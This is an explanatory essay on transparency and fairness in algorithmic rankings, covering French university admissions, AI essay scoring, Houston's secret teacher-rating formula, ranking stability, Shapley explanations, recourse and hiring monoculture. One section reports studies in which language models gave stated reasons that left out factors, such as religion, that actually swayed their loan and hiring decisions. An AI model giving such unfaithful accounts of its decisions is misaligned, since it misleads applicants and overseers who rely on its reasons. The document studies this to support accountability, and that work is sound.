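Applicants can see in advance what knowledge and skills a course expects. A 2018 French law kept the rest largely confidential, and only an applicant who had already received a decision could ask how the committee had judged the application, and why. UNEF, a students' union, argued that this unlawfully hid the algorithms from the public. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020), on the condition that, once the annual admissions round is over, every institution publish the criteria it used and state how far it relied on an algorithm.

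The Council accepted that confidentiality protects the independence of the committees. It also pointed out that no institution may base a decision on an algorithm alone. The duty to publish comes from the public's right under the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man to call officials to account, not from European data protection law.

UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) was too optimistic in celebrating the ruling as the end of opacity. According to a French government reply in the Assemblée nationale, courses publish more than 11,000 reports a year, but committees still don't have to release every document and can withhold any algorithm they use. A list of criteria helps applicants choose where to apply, but nobody can recalculate a rank from it. Applicants can ask for more information, including the weight of the general criteria, only after they have been rejected. The published report also comes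 out too late for that year's applicants, though next year's can use it if the committee keeps the same criteria.

### AI readers in American admissions

American universities have recently begun to use AI on parts of the application that people used to read. *Can AI Transform Graduate Computer Science Admissions?* (2025) reports that undergraduate applications rose by 41% between 2019–20 and 2023–24, and that several universities now use AI to evaluate transcripts, extract information from essays and score applications. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) says Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology are among the universities turning to these tools, and predicts that thousands of students will get faster decisions.

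Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Previously, two members of staff scored each essay. From the next round, one person and one AI model would do so, with the model used to "confirm, not replace" the human score, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). A university spokesman told WSLS that grading and scoring "are by people and people alone" (*VT to incorporate AI in its admissions process*, 2025).

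That is hard to reconcile with the new arrangement, in which software replaces the second reader. The model influences decisions when it disagrees with the first reader, and how much depends on what staff do next. Two human readers also disagree, and a model may well be more consistent than a tired person on the hundredth essay. But if the model regularly underrates an unusual style of writing, it will do so in every essay it reads, whereas a human reader with the same prejudice sees only some of them. Applicants normally get a decision but no essay score, so they have no equivalent of the teacher's grade that helped English pupils see that something was wrong.

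### Houston's teachers and a score nobody could check

Pupils' test results can also be used to rank their teachers. Between 2011 and 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software, called EVAAS, estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved in standardised tests compared with the state average. It then divided this "value-added" score by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in it:

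index = value-added score ÷ standard error

Teachers with an index below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. In a hypothetical case, two teachers' pupils both fall 3 points short of average growth. Dividing by standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6 gives indexes of −2.14 and −1.88, so only the first teacher gets the lowest rating. The first teacher's standard error may be smaller only because that teacher had more pupils, which makes the estimate more certain.

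The ratings threatened teachers' jobs. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of those it rated ineffective, and in three successive years it reported that 20%, 24% and 25% of them had left. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

SAS kept its method a trade secret, even from the district, which did not check the scores. The union's expert could not reproduce them despite having far more access than any teacher would. Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and could alter everyone else's results. Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility" in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017). Because each score depended on the others, teachers could not verify their own without everyone's data.

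Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples were destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court ruled that this was unfair. Smith thought the teachers' position was worse in one respect, since chemists agree on how to detect cocaine but researchers dispute how to measure good teaching. He ruled that the claim of unfair procedure could go to trial.

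He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to judge teachers. One of their own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers therefore succeeded because they could not check the scores, and they did not have to prove the scores wrong.

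Eric Loomis had made a similar complaint about COMPAS in Wisconsin and lost. One difference is that he could check the answers and criminal record behind his score, while the teachers lacked much of the data behind theirs. The courts also differed on how much the scores mattered. Houston's lawyers argued that a rating was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, much as the Wisconsin court had said of COMPAS. Smith did not believe an officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

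The district settled the case before trial. In October 2017 it agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release reposted by Ravitch (2017). It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. SAS kept its formula secret, and the teachers who had already lost their jobs still could not find out whether their scores were right.

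## Would publishing the formula show people why they rank where they do?

Houston's teachers could not check their scores partly because SAS kept its method secret. But in a 2016 blog post, the computer scientist Stoyanovich and the law professor Goodman argued that publishing a ranking formula would not be enough. People may still not understand their own results, they wrote, because a rank depends on how the formula combines with everyone's data.

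Suppose the employer in the six-applicant example announces that the test and experience each count for half. C can now calculate a score of 77, but can't tell whether that is enough to get a job without seeing B's score of 78. University league tables often disclose less. Yuan and colleagues point out that publishers typically list the factors and their weights, such as 22% for graduation and retention rates at US News, but don't give an exact formula or any way to check the method.

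### A large weight can have little effect

Stoyanovich and Goodman imagine a formula behind a ranking of 51 American computer science departments. It gives 50% of the weight to students' average mark on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study, 30% to publications and 20% to the number of faculty. Department size does most to separate the top of the list from the rest, even though it has the smallest weight and the GRE looks most important. Among the departments at the top and bottom of the list, average GRE marks range only from 772 to 800, while faculty numbers range from 14 to 122. Larger departments also publish more, so size in effect counts twice.

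A list of weights is incomplete without the rule for putting the attributes on a common scale, because that rule also affects how much each attribute influences the ranking. For example, stretching the GRE averages so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 100 would restore much of their influence.

*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with eight invented college applicants. School grades and an admissions test count for 40% each and an essay for 20%, yet sorting the applicants by essay alone produces the same top four, in the same order, as the full formula. For six of the eight, grades and test results add up to the same total, so only the essay separates them. Applicants can still work out from the weights how much one more point would add to their score, but a higher score may not bring a higher rank. If the third-placed applicant's essay improves from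 4 to 5, their score rises from 4.4 to 4.6, which only ties them with the two applicants above, and their rank stays the same.

### Slightly different weights, different winners

The employer in the six-applicant example could just as easily have counted the test for 60% and experience for 40%. C would then score 78.4 and B 76.4, and C would get the second job. C ranks above B whenever the test counts for more than about 53%.

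| Weight of the test | Who gets the two jobs |
|---|---|
| Below 42% | B and D |
| 42% to 53% | A and B |
| Above 53% | A and C |

Each applicant's marks are the same in all these rows. The top four applicants each win under some weights and lose under others, while E and F lose under all of them. C could therefore fairly object that the choice of weights decided the result, but F could not.

*On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) measures this as a ranking's *stability*, the share of all possible weightings that produce exactly the same order. With two attributes, each weighting is a direction between two axes at right angles, so stability is the angle over which the order stays the same, divided by 90 degrees. The order A, B, C, D, E, F holds while the test's weight is between 47.8% and 53.3%. This range spans 6.3 degrees, so the ranking's stability is 7%.

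The six applicants can come out in eight different orders. The most stable order, with a stability of 34%, puts D first and B second and leaves A without a job. Every weighting that counts the test for less than 37.5% produces this order, so an employer who cares about the test has no reason to adopt it. Asudeh and colleagues therefore let producers search only among weights they consider reasonable.

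They also tested published rankings. The website CSMetrics ranks computer science institutions by a weighted mix of past citations and predicted future ones. Different weights could put its top 100 in 336 different orders. Its default order was only the 108th most stable, and the most stable one moved Cornell from 11th place into the top ten. FIFA, football's governing body, used its ranking of national teams for the 2018 World Cup draw. Even when compared only with orders produced by weights very close to FIFA's own, the official order was not among the 100 most stable.

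Low stability is weak evidence that a producer "cherry-picked" the weights to get a particular result, though Asudeh and colleagues suggest it may be a sign of this. The default CSMetrics order had a stability of 0.32%, close to the average of 0.30% for 336 orders, so a producer who wasn't seeking a particular result could easily have chosen weights that gave that order.

The measure also gives a swap between 80th and 81st place the same weight as a complete reversal of the list. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a measure for one item at a time. The user decides how large a change in the item's data is reasonable and how many places of movement matter. An algorithm then samples reasonable changes and estimates what share of them would leave the item roughly where it was. The algorithm only has to run the ranker, so it works even when nobody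 can read the formula.

C's place is fragile in this sense. Three more marks on the test would have put C second, and three fewer would have put C fourth. E would have stayed fifth either way. Campbell calls a group of near-equals such as A to D a *dense region*. An employer who finds one around the cutoff has good reason to look again at everyone in it before treating their order as meaningful.

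### Copying the ranker, or trying out changes

Outsiders can sometimes build a *proxy model*, a simpler model that imitates the ranker. They collect the ranker's scores or ranks and facts about the people or institutions it ranked, then train the proxy to predict those scores or ranks from the facts. The proxy's weights suggest which facts lead to a higher rank.

Stoyanovich, Miklau and Goodman (2016), in *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, built a proxy for CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications across research areas. The proxy gave the number of faculty a weight of 1.02. The next largest weight was 0.05, for a department's size band, and the weights for average GRE scores and admission rates were close to zero. The attributes use different units, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap. They concluded that the site ranks largely by number of faculty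 and so favours large departments. CSRankings publishes its formula, but the formula counts papers and doesn't mention faculty size, so reading it would not have made this obvious.

A proxy shows which features are associated with rank, but acting on those associations may not improve a rank. For example, a proxy might associate larger departments with higher ranks, but a department that hired ten people who never published would grow without rising in the ranking. A proxy can also reproduce a ranker's results while calculating them quite differently. Job applicants could rarely build one, because they would need many other people's CVs and scores. Erin Kistler, the PayPal applicant, does not even have her own score.

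A person with access to the ranker could change an input and see how the ranking changes. Google's What-If Tool lets users do this with machine-learning models, and Stoyanovich and Goodman propose a similar widget for people and institutions in a ranking. C could enter a test mark of 87 and see that it would put C in second place. Glenn Rodríguez could have used such a tool to measure the effect of the error in his COMPAS assessment.

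Such a tool works only if the producer gives the people being ranked access to the ranker. In a live competition, its answer also depends on the other applicants staying as they are.

### A label for the whole ranking

Stoyanovich and Goodman compare rankings to packaged food. Shoppers don't have to test food in a laboratory, because the manufacturer prints what is in it on the packet. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018), in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, built a web tool, Ranking Facts, that produces a comparable label with several panels:

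- *Recipe* lists the attributes in the formula and their weights.
- *Ingredients* lists the attributes most closely associated with a high rank, including any that the formula leaves out.
- *Stability* fits a straight line to the scores from the top of the list downwards. If the line is nearly flat, neighbours have similar scores and small changes could reorder them.
- *Fairness* tests whether members of a chosen group appear high in the list as often as their numbers would suggest.
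- *Diversity* compares the make-up of the top ten with that of the whole list.

The tool's example also ranks computer science departments. The GRE appears in the recipe but not among the ingredients, and the top ten contains only large departments. A prospective student could learn from the label that a small department's low rank is weak evidence of its quality.

The label would help C less, because it describes the ranking as a whole. C would learn that the scores near the top are close together, but not why C came third. To make a label, someone has to upload the full dataset and specify the formula, according to Zehlike and colleagues. An employer could do that but an applicant could not, so applicants would see a label only if the employer chose to make one or was required to.

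### How much did each mark move B?

Researchers have explained individual ranks using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing an outcome among the factors that jointly produced it. The method starts with no information about the person, adds their attributes one at a time, and records how many places they rise or fall with each addition. An attribute's effect can depend on which others have already been added, so the method averages it over every possible order.

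B, for example, came second with equal weights. Before the employer looks at any marks, B's expected rank is 3.5, the middle of the list. B would rank 4th on the test alone, 2nd on experience alone, and 2nd on both together.

| Order of adding the marks | Effect of the test | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then experience | 3.5 to 4: loses 0.5 | 4 to 2: gains 2 |
| Experience, then test | 2 to 2: no change | 3.5 to 2: gains 1.5 |
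| Average | loses 0.25 | gains 1.75 |

The two averages add up to 1.5, which is how far B finished above the middle. The test lowered B by a quarter of a place and experience raised B by one and three-quarters, although the formula weights them equally. These figures explain B's position but don't show where further effort would help. One more mark on either would raise B's score by the same amount.

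ShaRP, the software that Pliatsika and colleagues built, fills in the missing attribute with other people's values and averages the resulting ranks, instead of ignoring the attribute. By this method, the test lowers B by 0.05 places and experience raises B by 1.55, which still gives a total gain of 1.5. Both methods are reasonable, so an employer who told B exactly how much the test had hurt would be presenting the result of a technical choice as a fact.

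Most explanation software analyses scores, but the factor that contributes most to a score can differ from the one that contributes most to the rank. For Texas A&M's computer science department, interdisciplinary research contributed most to the score, while systems research contributed most to the rank. Explanation software can also help auditors. In a test on applicants to a moving company, one machine-learned ranker placed people largely by sex and race, and the ability to lift weights had little effect in parts of the list.

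Calculating an explanation exactly becomes slow as the number of attributes grows, because each extra attribute doubles the number of combinations. With ten attributes and about 3,500 people, explaining one person's rank took over half an hour. Sampling cut this to under ten seconds with little loss of accuracy. It is less clear whether the people ranked would understand the explanations. In a small study, seven people who saw explanations of ranks answered 73% of questions correctly, and six who saw explanations of scores answered 67% correctly. The groups were too small to show a real difference, and all 13 participants worked or studied at a university.

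Shapley values can also show how much the producer's choice of weights mattered. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) uses them to compare the actual weights with plausible alternatives and measure how much each choice affected one person's position or whether that person made the top k. C would probably find this more useful than an account of C's own marks. The paper proves that exact answers are often impractical to compute when there are many attributes, but sampling gives a workable approximation.

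All these methods require data that a ranked person rarely has. ShaRP, for example, inserts altered versions of one person's data into the full list and reruns the ranker each time. The producer or an auditor would therefore have to do the calculation and pass on the result.

### Do a language model's stated reasons fit its decisions?

Employers who rank with a language model can ask it for its reasons, but those reasons may be wrong. In the résumé tests described earlier, models cited "better formatting" when the formatting hardly differed, and later work suggests that similar problems also occur when candidates are not tied.

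*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. The researchers' software proposed facts that might influence a decision and wrote two versions of each application, one with the fact and one without. It then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's written reasoning cited the fact. The paper counts an influence as unstated if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

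Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where mentioning it changed the decision. In one of these cases, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other. In hiring, Gemma 3 27B favoured women by 5 points and QwQ-32B favoured candidates with better Spanish by 4 points, mostly without citing these factors.

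These effects are small, and about a third of those the researchers detected had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. The models date from 2025, and in many other combinations of model and fact, the reasoning did mention what had influenced the decision. But if a decision did depend on an unstated factor, the applicant would have no way to notice, because the letter would cite a debt ratio and that ratio would be correct.

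Applicants can compare each line of a qualifications checklist with their résumé, which seems to make it easier to verify. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from résumés, the best of their four models marked them as missing 87% of the time and the worst only 26%. The models' justifications usually fitted their decisions, except when someone without authority got a model to reverse its decision. Roy and colleagues also caution that a justification can fit both the résumé and the decision without showing how the model reached it. Changing the relevant fact and running the model again is a stronger test, but applicants need the producer's help for that too.

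### What do producers have good reason to hide?

Producers worry that people will game a formula once they know it. The concern is reasonable for attributes that are easy to fake, such as keywords in a CV, and Yang and colleagues note that unstable rankings are especially easy to manipulate. It applies much less to a supervised test, where people usually have to learn more to get a higher mark, and not at all to age at first arrest, which a prisoner can't change. A producer could therefore publish the attributes that are hard to fake and withhold the others.

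Vendors such as Northpointe and SAS have also invoked trade secrets. They have paid to develop their methods, and a competitor could copy a published one. But explaining one person's result doesn't require publishing the method, and secrecy protects simple formulas poorly anyway. If A and B compare their marks and scores, they can write two equations:

90 × test weight + 70 × experience weight = 80

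70 × test weight + 86 × experience weight = 78

The only solution is 0.5 for each weight. A learned model with hundreds of attributes would be far harder to recover, so vendors of such models have more to protect. The results of these models are also the hardest for people to work out for themselves.

Some scholars would keep the formula secret and use audits or cryptographic proofs to check that the ranker works as promised. Stoyanovich and Goodman accept these methods as valid but object that the methods leave the work to outsiders, who may not know what to look for, when the vendor could explain its product more easily. They also see a public interest in the formula itself, because it reflects a view of what makes a good student or a good school, and people can't dispute that view without knowing it. This argument is strongest for courts and schools, whose choices the public has to live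 with, and it holds even if the formula doesn't explain anyone's rank.

Other people's privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because a full explanation of C's rank involves A's and B's records. Even a what-if tool can reveal information from those records. C could raise the test mark in the tool step by step until C tied with second place, and would then know that B had scored 78. The producer could prevent this by comparing C with last year's applicants, much as COMPAS compares defendants with a fixed norm group, but C would then get only an approximate rank.

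In a larger competition, the employer could give C much of what C needs while exposing hardly anyone. It could send each applicant their recorded marks, their score and the cutoff. C could then spot a missing job and see how close the result was. With six applicants, the cutoff reveals B's score to anyone who knows that B came second, but with tens of thousands, hardly anyone could tell whose score it was.

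## Can a ranked person rise by improving, or escape by applying elsewhere?

Suppose the employer does send C a letter with the recorded marks, the score of 77 and the cutoff of 78. C could try to get a better result by raising the test mark, or could apply to another employer. Raising the mark may not be enough because other applicants can improve too, and applying elsewhere may fail because other employers may use the same ranker.

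### The cheapest way to reach the cutoff

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, define recourse for one person as an optimisation problem:

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = accept

Here x is the person's current attributes, x′ is a changed set, c measures how hard it is to get from x to x′, and f is the decision rule. The person should aim for the easiest profile to reach that f would accept. If there are only k places, f produces a score and the condition for acceptance becomes f(x′) ≥ s, where s is the k-th highest score.

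The advice depends heavily on how the producer measures cost. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, assume that cost rises with the square of the change, because large improvements are disproportionately hard. For a ranker that adds up weighted attributes, they prove that the lowest possible cost is

cost = gap² ÷ (2 × W)

The gap is the person's distance below the cutoff, and W is the sum of the squared weights of the attributes the person can change. If C and D can change only their test marks, which have a weight of 0.5, W is 0.25. Closing C's gap of 1 then takes 2 units of effort, and closing D's gap of 2 takes 8, so doubling the gap quadruples the effort.

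Recourse takes more effort when a score includes attributes that nobody can change, because they leave less weight on the others. Halving the weight of the test would quadruple the effort needed to close the same gap. If the test had no weight, studying wouldn't help, and C would be in much the same position as a Louisiana prisoner whose TIGER score depends on his past. Recourse software can treat attributes such as age as fixed, which prevents absurd advice but doesn't give the person anything useful to do.

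### C and D both follow the advice

Suppose the employer treats the first ranking as provisional, announces the cutoff of 78 and gives everyone three months to improve. C needs two more test marks and gains four to be safe. D needs four and gains seven. A and B, who expect to get the jobs, do nothing.

| Applicant | Score before | Score after | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
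| A | 80 | 80 | job | job |
| D | 76 | 79.5 | no job | job |
| C | 77 | 79 | no job | no job |
| B | 78 | 78 | job | no job |

C beat the announced cutoff by a point and still has no job, because D's improvement raised the cutoff to 79.5. B loses a job without getting any worse. The advice would have worked if only C or only D had followed it, but there were only two jobs and A kept one of them.

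Fonseca and colleagues measure this problem with *recourse reliability*, the share of people who acted on the advice and reached the previous cutoff who then got a place. Here C and D both reached 78 and only D got a job, so reliability is 50%.

They simulated such a competition over 50 rounds, starting with 100 people. In each round the top 10 won a place and left, the losers received advice, and between 8 and 12 newcomers arrived. In a version where everyone who acted on the advice hit the target exactly, the cutoff barely moved, but reliability fell over time. It was close to zero when about half or more of the losers acted and at least 9 newcomers arrived per round. People who followed the advice often ended up with the same score, so many of them tied for a few places. A stable cutoff is therefore poor evidence that the advice works.

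In another version, people could overshoot or undershoot. The cutoff fell when fewer newcomers arrived than there were places. Advice is reliable when the cutoff falls, but people may work harder than they need to.

These simulations use invented people with two attributes each, so they can't show how often real advice fails. Fonseca and colleagues propose a more honest letter, which would tell people that if they make certain changes by a certain date, they will have a stated chance of success. A university could also run such a simulation before setting its intake, and choose a number of places that keeps the cutoff steady.

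### Can better advice solve the problem?

A producer could try to predict the new cutoff before advising anyone. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, designed an algorithm that chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, allowing for the fact that the cutoff will move once people act. It balances two quantities:

minimise cost − λ × validity

*Validity* is the share of all initially rejected people who get a place under the updated cutoff, including those who received no advice. *Cost* is the average effort across the same group, including effort that didn't win a place. The number λ sets how much effort a given gain in validity is worth.

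Jabbari tested the algorithm by simulating how people would respond, using four real datasets about income and credit and two synthetic ones, usually with places for 40% of people. Advising everyone who could reach the old cutoff to aim for it led them to spend effort but hardly raised validity compared with giving no advice.

Higher targets worked better but required people to change much more. In one test on Californian income data, Jabbari raised the limit on how much each person could change. Validity rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average change, measured as the distance between a person's old and new attributes, rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the higher limit, giving everyone the same target achieved about the same validity with an average change of only 0.61, so the extra effort required by personal targets brought little or no benefit.

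A validity of 51.4% counts the people who gain a place but leaves out those who lose one. If 60 of every 100 people start without a place, about 31 of them now get one. The number of places hasn't changed, so about 31 of the 40 people who originally had one must have lost it. Even perfect advice could not raise validity above 67% in this setting, and reaching 67% would mean displacing all 40.

The algorithm can also save effort by leaving people out. In a test on invented data, giving targets to everyone who could reach the old cutoff, instead of a selected group, raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223 and validity only from 13.9% to 14.4%. But the people left out may come disproportionately from one group. On another income dataset, the algorithm advised 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women, and the chances of a place rose by about 23 percentage points for men and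 11 for women. Jabbari had not given it a goal of treating groups equally. Some of the people left out might also have wanted to try. These results are all experimental, and Jabbari does not prove that the algorithm finds the best policy.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) try to give advice that stays valid for a set number of rounds, so that people have time to act on it. In a simulated market where discouraged people drop out, their software learns by trial and error which target to set. They also track how many people manage to follow the advice, because a system could look perfectly reliable by setting targets that almost nobody reaches. In their simulations, the method balanced reliable advice with reachable targets better than earlier methods did. But if more people reach the target than there are places, some of them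 will still miss out.

### Do early winners stay ahead?

Yang and Zhu model a ranking whose weights change as well as its cutoff. In every round, the producer resets the weights to match the average profile of the people currently selected. Those who weren't selected then improve in the direction the new weights reward, until the effort is no longer worthwhile. The people selected early therefore set both the standard and the direction in which everyone else has to improve. Real rankers can work a little like this. For example, Eightfold's software compares applicants with an employer's high-performing staff.

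Yang and Zhu prove that the process stabilizes only when each rejected person either can't change anything that would help or doesn't think further effort is worthwhile. In the first case, the ranker selects entirely on attributes that nobody can change, and the gap between the two groups is permanent.

Their claim that competition can widen gaps has weaker support. They say the gap grows whenever the average profile of the selected group moves further than that of the rejected group, but they don't prove this, and it can be false if the two averages move in different directions. They ran one simulation, in which students could raise their GRE scores, up to the maximum of 340, but not their college grades. GRE scores rose quickly for about 20 rounds and then levelled off near the maximum. The scores eventually became more alike, so the simulation is better evidence of a rising standard than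 of a widening gap. Everyone had worked harder for the same number of places, and whether that effort was wasted depends partly on whether the students learned something or only got better at the test.

### A second chance can replace a first one

Offering recourse can hurt people even when places are unlimited. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2026) proves this for a decision-maker such as a bank, which sees only an estimate of how likely each applicant is to be profitable. In the paper's numerical example, a profitable customer earns the bank 1 and an unprofitable one costs it 1.5. If the bank can only accept or reject, it accepts everyone with at least a 60% chance of being profitable, because it breaks even at 60% (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5).

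Now suppose the bank has a third option: it can accept applicants on condition that they first pay off some debt. This helps the bank because people who pay off the debt become better customers, while unprofitable customers find it harder to do and give up more often. The bank therefore imposes the condition on some applicants it would previously have accepted outright, as well as some it would have rejected.

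| Chance of being profitable | Without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36.2% | reject | reject |
| 36.2% to 60% | reject | conditional offer |
| 60% to 66.1% | accept | conditional offer |
| 66.1% and above | accept | accept |

People in the second row gain a chance at the loan that they didn't have before. Those in the third row would have got the loan outright, but now have to complete a task to earn it. With the example's numbers, only about 21 to 27% of them would do so.

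The paper proves that both groups exist whenever the task is too small to make every customer profitable or to deter all the unprofitable ones, and the bank would rather accept a customer who is sure to be profitable than risk losing them. It does not settle what happens when banks compete. A rival could win the people in the third row by accepting them outright, which might discourage the bank from setting the condition.

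Apple runs a programme of this kind for its credit card. It invites some rejected applicants to follow a personal plan, and one applicant reported having to cut card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. Apple said in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had got the card after completing the programme. That is a substantial benefit if all of them would otherwise have stayed rejected, but Apple might have accepted some of them outright if the programme hadn't existed.

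### Sending applicants to different employers

If too many people are improving to qualify for the same places, some could aim elsewhere. Suppose two employers have one job each. To qualify at the first, C needs 2 more marks and D needs 4. At the second, C needs 3 and D needs 12. Both would prefer the first employer. If C takes that job, D has to gain 12 marks to get the other, and together they need 14. If C goes to the second employer and D to the first, they need only 7.

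*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) generalizes this into a matching problem. It converts each cost into a benefit that shrinks as the cost grows, then finds the assignment with the highest total benefit. The *welfare gap* is the difference between that total and the total if everyone could have their lowest-cost option. The gap can be zero only if there are at least as many places as people, and the places are distributed to match people's lowest-cost options.

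The method assumes a central planner who knows how hard each route is for each person and can assign people to places. A national admissions system might come close, but a job market has no such planner. C might also reasonably object to taking the harder route for D's benefit.

### Ten employers, one ranker

Without a planner, C can apply to more employers. Suppose each of ten employers rejects 80% of applicants. If their rankings are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten use one ranker and the same criteria, the chance is 80%, because every application gets the same result.

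| Employers applied to | Rejected by all, independent rankings | Rejected by all, one shared ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 80% |

If ten employers each interview a fifth of the same applicants, an applicant gets two interviews on average, whether or not the employers share a ranker. With a shared ranker, though, the same fifth get all ten interviews and the rest get none. Someone like Derek Mobley, who reports more than 100 rejections, can't tell whether 100 employers judged him or one program did so 100 times.

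*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same or very similar algorithms by many decision-makers. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) credits the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with comparing it to planting one crop everywhere, so that a single disease can destroy the whole harvest.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture can hurt employers too. In their model, two employers hire one after the other from the same candidates, and each can rank them with its own human reviewer or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either reviewer. They proved that each employer can be better off choosing the algorithm whichever the other chooses, even though the two would make better hires overall if both used reviewers.

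An invented example shows how this can happen. One candidate in a large pool is excellent and the rest are ordinary. A reviewer ranks the excellent candidate first 40% of the time. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 50% of the time and second 12% of the time. A coin toss decides the order in which the employers hire. The table gives the first employer's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, averaged over the toss.

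| | Rival uses a reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses a reviewer | 32% | 30% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 40% | 31% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both employers adopt it and end up with 31% each instead of 32%. When the algorithm misses the excellent candidate, both employers miss them. Two reviewers make more mistakes than the algorithm, but the second can catch what the first missed.

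The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason doesn't necessarily wrong that person, who can apply elsewhere. The wrong arises when the same arbitrary rule shuts someone out of a large part of the job market without good reason. For example, Pooja Nadar would lose one job if a single employer used the language model that scored her résumé far below Pooja Duraisamy's identical one, and perhaps a career if every employer used it. Creel and Hellman therefore care less about removing every arbitrary feature than about keeping the same ones from being repeated across employers, for instance by adding some randomness to decisions.

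The argument is weaker when the shared ranker is right. If somebody lacks a licence that every employer requires, ten identical rejections are consistent and fair. So it matters how often rankers agree, and whether they agree because they measure people's qualifications correctly or because they make the same mistakes.

### How often do rankers reject the same people?

The best evidence from real applications comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from the vendor pymetrics of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days,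 so one bad session could count against them in every application they made during that time.

On average, the models recommended rejecting 42% of applicants. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the recommendations had been independent, each with a 42% chance of being negative, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

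Some of this excess could reflect real differences between applicants, which the researchers could not measure. They compared the records with invented applications that the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large companies, and found that rejections of the invented applicants looked independent. This comparison is limited because the economists had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ more, so even employers deciding independently would often reject the same weak ones.

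Applying widely did help. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant received recommendations from at least 52. A recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter, and nobody can apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

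Buying from different vendors may not help much if their products rely on similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

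Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. They simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

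Bone and colleagues tested ten newer models that anyone can download. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a job, and a candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. The models excluded 5.6% of candidates before *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, and 17.3% after it. Independent coin tosses would exclude about 1%.

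Much of the increase seems to have come from better judgement, because the post-trained models relied more on qualifications. But eight of the ten models also shifted against older candidates. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates whose graduation dates implied they were 45 or older and 14.5% for those 35 or under. The test probably overstates how completely the models would shut people out, because each candidate faced the same single rival every time, while real applicants face different competitors at each employer.

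### Who gains when employers agree?

A count of rejections doesn't show who ends up without a job, because an applicant with ten offers can accept only one, and the other nine employers then go further down their lists. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 60 applicants and 30 employers with one job each. Thirty people end up without a job however the employers rank them, so monoculture mainly affects which people those are.

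The applicants who were hired did best when all the employers used the same model. Those at the top of the shared ranking had offers from every employer and could choose the one they liked most. This supports Peng and Garg's earlier theoretical argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. But the measure leaves out people who didn't find a job, and they would tend to be rejected again if the same employers hired again with the same model.

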